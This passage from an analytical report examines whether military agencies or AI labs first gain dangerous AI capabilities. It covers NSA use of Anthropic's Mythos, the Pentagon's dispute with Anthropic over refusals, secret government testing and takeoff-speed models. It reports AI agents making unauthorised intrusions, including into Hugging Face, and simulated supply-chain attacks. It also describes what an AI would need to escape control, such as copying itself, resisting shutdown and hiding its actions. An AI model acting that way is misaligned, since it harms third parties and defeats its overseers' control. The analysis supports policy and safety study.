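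Axios reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos despite a blacklist, but Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to its article *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*. Better evidence came in June, when Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems", attributing the claim to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. A US official then confirmed that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in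 classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA declined to comment.

Other reports concern attacks on foreign networks. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to customise Mythos and guide its use. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, reports that the NSA tried the model on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses. In August the New York Times reported that the agency was also assessing whether Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

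The NSA has not publicly confirmed any of this. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", but he did not name the models the agency uses, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Several of the reports rely on anonymous officials who may be the same people. The NSA still very likely used Mythos Preview, since a senator, an unnamed US official and three news organisations have described its use. Whether it has used Mythos in a live attack is unknown.

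In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company complied by disabling them for all customers. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, until the administration lifted the restrictions. An agency that relies on a company's service can lose a model suddenly in this way, a risk it could avoid by running a copy on its own computers.

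### What the NSA could have first

The NSA could plausibly be the first to have a dangerous capability, through a customised version of a company's model. If Anthropic's engineers adapted Mythos to the agency's secret tools, the result would exist only at the NSA, and most of Anthropic's staff could not lawfully see it. No public test covers such a version. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker, but it expects results to improve with better supporting software, larger budgets and a human guide, all of which the NSA can provide. At $168 a run, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000, about the annual salary of one senior civil servant.

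Anthropic said in June that its partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Companies generally fix such flaws, but an intelligence agency may keep some secret to use in its own attacks. Even without AI, a government agency has had a dangerous cyber capability first and then lost control of it. The NSA kept EternalBlue, an attack on a flaw in Microsoft Windows, secret for years. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it, and a month later criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

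The lead from customising a model might not last long. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task AI models could complete was doubling every four to five months. Suppose that an agency's version can complete tasks *k* times as long as the standard one, and that the doubling time is *d*. The labs' ordinary models would catch up after

*d* × log₂ *k*,

which is four to five months if *k* is 2, and eight to ten months if it is 4. Nobody has published a value for *k*. The agency could renew its lead by customising each new model, but it would then depend on the labs for each one.

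Cryptography is one test of whether agencies or companies are ahead, since breaking codes is one of the NSA's main jobs. In December 2026 the NSA urged government agencies to strengthen their systems after AI companies found weaknesses in some current cryptography, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that US agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate, widespread threat. The companies appear to have been first, but the NSA may already have known about the weaknesses and kept them secret. In 1994 a member of the IBM team that designed a widely used cipher in the 1970s revealed that IBM and the NSA had known during that decade of an attack that academics did not publish until around 1990.

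Future comparisons may be harder because the government is making more of its testing secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of AI cyber skills. Breaking Defense reports that developers may not learn the results. If so, the NSA could know more about a model's hacking ability than the company that trained it. A June letter from Senator Ted Budd (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) cites reports that the government's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

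### Versions without refusals

A "helpful-only" model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Labs make such versions because refusals would hide what a model can do. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic had helpful-only copies of Mythos Preview alongside the normal model during training. Anthropic gave one to participants in a trial that tested whether AI helps people write virology protocols, and compared them with people who used Opus 4.6 or no AI.

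A lab is therefore almost always first to have a helpful-only version of its own model. Government testers may come next, since AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. Those versions were not necessarily helpful-only, because a company can switch off its separate filters and leave the model's learned refusals in place. These refusals can make a large difference. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

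Companies also make special versions of their models for governments. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when working with classified material. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to governments in April 2026, while Mythos Preview was available to only a few agencies. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO staff built and deployed AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help. The public got Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5, while selected organisations could use the full model. Governments can therefore get a more dangerous version than the public, although the lab still has it first.

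An agency could be the first to remove the refusals from an open-weight model, because it can do so without anyone's help. US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, is building systems that can switch between models, including open Chinese ones. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, discussed training a model "to go hack an entire country" in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He said existing rules on hospitals and schools would apply, and the command would test whether the model obeyed them.

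### Targeting and command

AI targeting capability appeared first in the military. A lab may have a model that can analyse images and rank options, but it has no intercepted communications, no list of enemy positions and no authority to strike. US forces combined those things with Claude in Maven, and no civilian company had a comparable system in use. The existence of such systems is public, but it remains secret how accurate they are, how long officers spend checking their suggestions, and how much of a commander's plan comes from a model.

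The danger here comes mainly from mistakes. The Minab school strike, which Pentagon investigators reportedly attributed in part to overreliance on Maven, did not require a model with goals of its own. A general ability to plan military campaigns would probably appear in a lab's model first, because it draws on the same skills as other planning. But an armed force would be the first to learn how it performs against a real enemy trying to deceive it.

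### Drones that act as a group

The record for drone groups is mixed. In 2016 the Pentagon released 103 small drones from three fighter jets over California, and the drones coordinated their formation without following pre-set paths. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University in China flew a group of ten through a bamboo forest using only onboard sensors and computers. Commercial light shows involve thousands of drones, but they follow planned routes and don't have to evade enemies.

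A military will almost certainly be the first to use groups of armed drones effectively, because it has the weapons, the test ranges and the experience of electronic jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its operator. The public does not know how many armed drones one person can supervise under jamming, or how often software chooses the target, and militaries have reason to conceal both.

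None of this requires a frontier model. A small drone can't carry the servers that run one, and even object-recognition models lose accuracy when engineers shrink them to fit. A frontier model could direct the drones from a headquarters, but jamming could cut its link to them.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Nuclear weapons design is the clearest example of a dangerous AI capability that could appear first inside a government. US law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, so a company cannot lawfully collect it to train a commercial model. If a model trained on real weapons designs exists, it is almost certainly in a government laboratory. Los Alamos has run an OpenAI model since 2025, but there is no public evidence that anyone trained it on weapons designs. A model trained on them would add little to the danger from a state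 that already has nuclear weapons. The larger worry is that someone could steal the model, although a thief would still need enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb.

Civilians are more likely to be the first to have dangerous AI capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons. Much of the relevant science is in open journals, and drug companies use similar methods to design medicines. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, reported reversing the part of their drug-design software that steered it away from toxic molecules. In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as likely to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of the new molecules, and turning one into a working weapon would take much more work.

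International treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, so a government with an AI system for designing them would have to hide the whole programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. A similar programme today could combine a helpful-only or open-weight model with unpublished test results that no AI lab has. There is no public evidence that any government has done this.

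### A dangerous tool or a system that can escape

Most of these capabilities could kill many people without making anyone more likely to lose control of an AI system. A drone group that mistakes a bus for an army truck has failed, but it does not plan to stop its operators from switching it off. To escape, a system would have to pursue a goal over many steps, get access it should not have, copy itself to other computers or otherwise resist shutdown, and hide what it was doing. A military that is first to build a better targeting system does not thereby have an AI that can do these things.

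Cyber operations are the exception, because an agent that attacks foreign networks has to steal passwords, move between computers and avoid detection, and it would need the same skills to escape its own operators. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web put the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that trained such a model to value successful intrusions above all else might make it more willing to do harm to finish a narrow task, a tendency Anthropic identified in its own models.

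There are good reasons to doubt that an AI skilled at hacking could also escape. A hacking agent can send commands across the world while its weights stay on the agency's servers, so operators can stop it by cutting the connection, unless it has already copied itself or left programs running elsewhere. To run a copy elsewhere, a frontier model would have to move a very large file and find enough chips. Novotny said that Cyber Command was testing different degrees of human oversight and would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". But he also said on a panel that the military's purpose was to some extent "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

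Much depends on how well the agency monitors its own AI agents. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encryption of the saved model, monitoring of all its actions and written reasoning, and an alignment test it must pass before internal use. A military could copy these measures, but it would not get them with the model's weights, and there is no public record of whether the NSA or Cyber Command has equivalents.

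An agent's deviation would also be harder to recognise in an agency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the deviation was obvious because any attack on an outside company was wrong. At an agency whose agents break into foreign systems every day, an extra intrusion might look like ordinary work to everyone except the few people who know the approved targets. The victim would also be less help in exposing the deviation. Hugging Face announced the intrusion within days, but a foreign ministry that caught an American agent would assume that Washington had sent it.

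## Is the line between the labs and the security state disappearing?

Asking whether a lab or an agency had a capability first assumes that they are separate organisations. In the United States they are becoming harder to separate. Anthropic's engineers have reportedly worked inside the NSA, the government has a programme to examine models before release, and a Pentagon official is building the system labs will use to report accidents. If officials ended up running a lab, its newest model would belong to a company and the state at the same time.

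### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists call the wider process securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies breaking the normal rules, for example through secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience does not accept this, the declaration is only a "securitizing move". Danger alone is not enough. Road accidents kill more people than terrorism in most countries, yet governments handle them with ordinary laws and budgets. Buzan and colleagues generally prefer to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them.

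CIA director John Ratcliffe has called AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026. President Trump has shown little concern about AI escaping control and talks mostly about keeping America's lead. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people inside his administration replied by asking about China. Officials focused on protecting that lead could take over many of the industry's decisions without making loss of control any less likely.

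Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Mexican broadcaster N+ published the report in Spanish. Companies, Congress and the courts have only partly accepted the administration's position. Companies have agreed to voluntary measures, Congress has asked why the government stopped publishing test results, and two courts have disagreed about how far the Pentagon may go.

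### Six degrees of involvement

A government can play at least six roles towards a frontier lab, each giving it more control than the last.

| Role | What the state does | United States in December 2026 | Who has a new model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys access to finished models | Yes | The lab |
| Security adviser | Helps labs protect models and handle incidents | Yes, through the voluntary practices of October | The lab |
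| Pre-release tester | Examines models before customers get them | Yes, with the labs' consent | The lab, perhaps by only days or weeks |
| Gatekeeper | Decides who may use a model or whether the lab may release it | For two weeks in June 2026 | The lab, with the state probably second |
| Director | Tells the lab what to build or supply | Threatened in February 2026 | The lab's staff, under state orders |
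| Owner | Holds the lab or its models | No known case | The state |

The roles can overlap, and a government can own part of a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and promised to be a passive shareholder.

The government's role as a customer expanded in 2025, when the Pentagon signed agreements with four labs. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, and together they covered prototypes for both office work and combat. Within eight months, one of them had led to the most serious dispute so far between the US government and an AI company.

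### What Anthropic would not sign

Anthropic was already close to the armed forces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. It also records that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting.

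Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or enforce the limits by technical means.

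In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Pentagon officials told the New York Times that Anthropic had presented 25 pages of restrictions. Over months of negotiation Anthropic gave up all but the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" would be too weak a limit. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

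Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any company having a say in military use of its products, pointing out that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles. In January he ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, so the eight companies that reached agreements for classified networks in May presumably accepted it. Thayer (2026) takes a similar view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that an essential supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses.

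The accountability argument is strong, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The missile comparison is weaker, because part of Anthropic's objection was that its product could not do the job safely, and a missile maker would also tell its customer if that were true of its missile.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

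Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two supply-chain laws. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

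### Two laws, two verdicts

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | District court, California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
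| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Latest position | Permanent injunction in force | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California the government abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. The judge found that distrust hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's continued negotiations with Anthropic after the designation. She ruled that the sanctions violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

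The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority saw a risk that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model again. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's alleged claim that a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

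Both pieces of evidence are open to question. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic resolved the problem. Amodei has said publicly that the company never objected to a particular military operation. However, the law required the majority to find only that Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, not that the risk was large, and the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

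Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision as of 20 November.

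The ruling gives the Pentagon a way to influence labs without directing or owning them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A lab that trains its models to refuse some orders could be one of them. Refusals can be a safety measure, but a commander who needs an answer during a battle has reason to see them as a fault. A lab that wants military customers now has another reason to remove them.

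### Replacing Claude, except where it mattered most

The Pentagon moved quickly to other suppliers. Officials told the New York Times in August that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude's government version had replaced it. Emil Michael later estimated about 90%, and expected the Pentagon to finish by the end of September. He told Vincent that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading company changes so often.

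In mid-July the Air Force told many contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now, partly because the outcome depended on the courts. The NSA kept using Mythos on an "experimental" basis. An official who had recently left said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

The episode shows that the government has a great deal of power over a lab's business but much less over its technology. The Pentagon could replace Claude because three or four companies made comparable general-purpose models. But for a while nobody else had a comparable model for finding software flaws, and the government made an exception for the company it had blacklisted.

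### Access before release

Governments have tested unreleased models for several years. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's standards agency, access to major new models before release. In 2026 much of the responsibility for testing moved to the intelligence agencies.

The change followed the announcement of Mythos Preview, which alarmed people in the administration. In May Trump dropped a draft order that would have required companies to submit models for a safety review of up to 90 days. On 2 June he signed a milder one, Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. A model that passes a secret threshold in the agencies' classified cyber tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The government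 then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The White House finished the testing framework by its early-August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Labs may decline to take part. That month officials also told the largest developers that the government would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or to break into classified systems and nuclear communications.

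Mythos Preview shows how much the order could shorten a lab's lead. Anthropic's staff had the model for 42 days before its first outside partners did. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had cooperated fully, officials could have had it after 12 days. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. His agency also attacks foreign networks, and what its testers learn about a model would be useful to the colleagues who do that.

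The federation objects that nobody outside could catch the NSA's mistakes, and that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the tests, because these centres do not depend on developers' money. But they do depend on Pentagon contracts, so they would not be independent of the armed forces.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train models to do well on a published test, and details of a cyber test might help attackers. But the secrecy goes well beyond test questions. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework and received 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The nonprofit's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that secret rules known only to powerful officials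 and companies invite corruption and avoidable mistakes.

The government can quickly decide who uses a model. In June, the administration used an export control to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. The ban covered some of the engineers who had built the models, and the administration lifted it two weeks later without explaining why. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, found it odd that the first use of export controls on AI was against an American company while the administration loosened controls on chips for China.

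CAISSI has meanwhile lost influence. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its findings. According to N+, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and a twentieth of the ceiling on one lab's Pentagon agreement. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor left after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISSI more attention and money.

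### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do, create teams to run those controls, work with outside auditors and have an independent committee oversee the teams. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

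Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

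The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the leaders ordered the president's science advisers to study risks, including "model control and accountability", and discussed no new laws. They also warned companies not to delay reporting incidents. Michael is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches and hacks.

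Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that justified its designation, and he will now receive the company's reports of its failures. He may handle them fairly, but Anthropic has reason to be careful about what it volunteers. The arrangement also means a Pentagon official could learn about a loss of control in a lab before the public does.

In early November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI and will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review reports that federal prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they seek to open investigations involving AI.

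On 3 December the force met the six companies to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that models do not get into systems "in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

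The third of the December tasks would address the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline, and the companies choose their own auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks in N+ what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluations. The accord formally leaves safety decisions with the companies, although some of the officials who follow their progress come from the intelligence services and the Pentagon.

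### One national project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the state to go much further. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He called it "The Project". He thought the labs might join more or less voluntarily, through something like defence contracts, and that a few hundred of their researchers would move to a secure site. His main reasons were that no startup could protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that a chain of command under elected leaders would be safer than one under company executives. He also thought a government with a secure lead could give up some of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner later founded a fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in people believing it will advance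 quickly.

The research group Convergence Analysis thinks an outright takeover is unlikely, and in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) it expects the government to gain influence through many smaller measures, such as security requirements and oversight of company management. That forecast fits 2026 better than a single government project does. The Pentagon has pressured a lab through contract terms and supply-chain law, and the NSA has gained a role in testing. But most of the new measures are voluntary, and an administration that rejects AI regulation may not want all the control it could take. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has time to come true.

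*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, concludes that a single project would probably be undesirable. It would end the race among Western companies, but the effect on the race with China is unclear, because China might respond by speeding up. Forethought is also unsure whether security would improve. A government could protect one project better than several companies protect theirs, but a single project would be a more valuable target. The clearest effect would be concentrated power, since one organisation would control the most capable AI and no competitor could offer an alternative.

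Security is one argument for central control. In 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was not yet well defended against sophisticated insiders, and the state knows more than any startup about keeping secrets. But the NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit to the Shadow Brokers. Coordination is a better argument. When OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, it could not be sure that its rivals would do the same. A single project would have no domestic competitors to worry about.

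The strongest objection is the loss of outside scrutiny. Hugging Face, independent researchers and METR helped the public learn what OpenAI's agents had done. In September an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and Trump then made a series of policy changes. An engineer who left a classified project could go to prison for explaining why. A company can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did. Staff in a state project could resign individually, but their employer would have no reason to refuse on their behalf.

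In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a US project openly seeking a decisive advantage through AI would lead rivals to sabotage it, perhaps by attacking its data centres. If they are right, a state project could bring on the conflict it was meant to prevent.

### When "civilian first" stops being testable

If a government only buys models or tests them for a few weeks, companies still use them before anyone else, although testing shortens the government's delay. That would no longer be true if officials had every new model on the same day as the lab's staff. This could happen without any change in ownership, for example if the government posted cleared staff permanently inside the companies.

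The claim can't be tested if the dates are secret. Outsiders know when Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview only because the company published the date. If the government classified a lab's training runs, the lab could no longer publish such dates. California probably could not enforce its law on internal use against a federal project. Michael's reporting system may hold a good record of which models failed and when, but the public might never see it.

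"Civilian" would also become hard to define. At Los Alamos, a private contractor runs the laboratory and employs its scientists, but nobody regards the nuclear weapons they design as civilian, because the government owns the site and decides what happens to their work. If an AI lab reached that position, the same engineers might still be the first to run each model. A loss of control would still begin in their data centre, but it would also be a failure of the security state.

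## How does the speed of AI progress change the order of events?

The leading lab has its newest model before soldiers can use it, whether a company or a government runs the lab. This head start matters more the faster AI improves. Forecasters call the speed at which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it "takeoff speed", and the case for expecting labs to lose control of AI before militaries do is much stronger if takeoff is fast.

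### What "slow" and "fast" mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first widely used definitions of slow, moderate and fast takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He reasoned that AI would improve faster if people put more effort into it or if improvements became easier to find, and that the effort could jump once the AI did the work itself. He thought two projects were unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. A military could then have the dangerous system first only by running the leading project, because it would have no time to adopt someone else's. A slow takeoff would give governments time to notice and intervene.

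Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined takeoff speed by economic growth in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output takes more than 20 years to double at recent growth rates, and even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in history. Bostrom would call its speed moderate. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would build a slightly worse AI before anyone built an extremely powerful one, and that people would put the worse one to use. If he is right, armed forces will already be using similar but weaker systems when the first AI that can escape is built.

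Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) defines takeoff as the time between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and being able to do all of them. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, which is long enough for a military a year behind civilian labs to reach much of the increase in capability before takeoff ends.

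In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, at the research group Forethought, estimated how fast AI could improve through better software alone, without extra chips, after it had replaced human AI researchers. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time. This acceleration wouldn't need factories or customers, so it could happen entirely inside one lab.

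### Multiplying the lag by the speed

The pace of progress turns a lag in months into a gap in capability. Let L be the months from a lab's first internal use of a model until military staff can open it, and let s be how many times faster than usual AI improves in those months. The military is then behind by

G = s × L

months of ordinary progress. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI capabilities are doubling roughly every four months. If that holds for the length of task that AI can complete, the lab's systems can handle tasks 2 to the power G/4 times as long as the military's.

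| Lag | Pace of progress | Gap in ordinary progress | Lab's task length compared with the military's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Ordinary | 12 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | Ordinary | 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | Twice ordinary | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | Ten times ordinary | 10 months | 5.7 times |

Faster research can cancel the benefit of faster procurement. If a military cuts its lag behind the labs from 12 months to one while research continues at its ordinary pace, the capability gap shrinks by 11 months of progress. If research speeds up tenfold in the meantime, a one-month lag equals ten months of progress at the ordinary pace, so the gap shrinks by only two. At twelve times the pace, it doesn't shrink at all. Only a military that gets each model on the same day as the lab's staff is unaffected by a speed-up.

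The three-month case is close to present conditions. It falls within the two to seven months estimated earlier for unclassified networks, and METR estimates Anthropic's pace at about twice the earlier one.

Progress also comes in jumps, because a lab moves forward when it finishes a model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's estimates to suggest that Mythos Preview packed about 8.6 months of progress into two. The author admits that reading the numbers by eye may have distorted the result, and the low end of Anthropic's range gives less than four months. Whatever the true figure, everyone without the model fell behind by that amount on the day Anthropic's staff began using it. The NSA was using it within 54 days, so its gap was large but brief.

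A wide gap makes the lab more likely to fail first, but how much more depends on the risk. Suppose that once models can escape at all, each month's worth of progress carries a risk r of losing control, and that a military runs the same risk from the day it gets the first such model. Only the lab can fail during the gap, and afterwards either is equally likely to. The chance that the lab fails first is then

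1 − e^(−rG) ÷ 2.

With a risk of 2% and a gap of 12 months, the lab fails first 61% of the time, not much above even odds. With a risk of 20%, it fails first 95% of the time. Nobody knows the real rates, but a long gap makes the lab the likely place for the first failure only if control is quite likely to fail during the gap.

### The slow path

In a slow takeoff, armed forces connect one generation of agents after another to supply records, intelligence reports and planning software. They give each new version a little more authority because the last one did well. None of these systems can yet defeat a determined attempt to shut it down, but they make mistakes, as a chatbot did when its false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Failures appear in military headquarters, banks and hospitals as well as in labs. Each organisation learns from the failures it hears about, but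 secrecy keeps outsiders from learning about many military failures.

Eventually a lab finishes a model that can hide its actions, copy itself and resist shutdown. The lab has a few months' head start, and its testers know roughly what to look for because weaker models have already failed in similar ways. If they miss the problem, the lab releases the model to customers. A military then replaces its older model with this one, in a system that already has data and permissions and that officers already trust. This last step could be quick, since the Pentagon needed only about six months to move most of its classified work from Claude to other models.

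From then on, the number of copies and which systems they can access matter more than who had the model first. A lab might still be the first to lose control, since it runs tens of thousands of agents with access to its own systems, but a military command or a power company could also be first.

### The fast path

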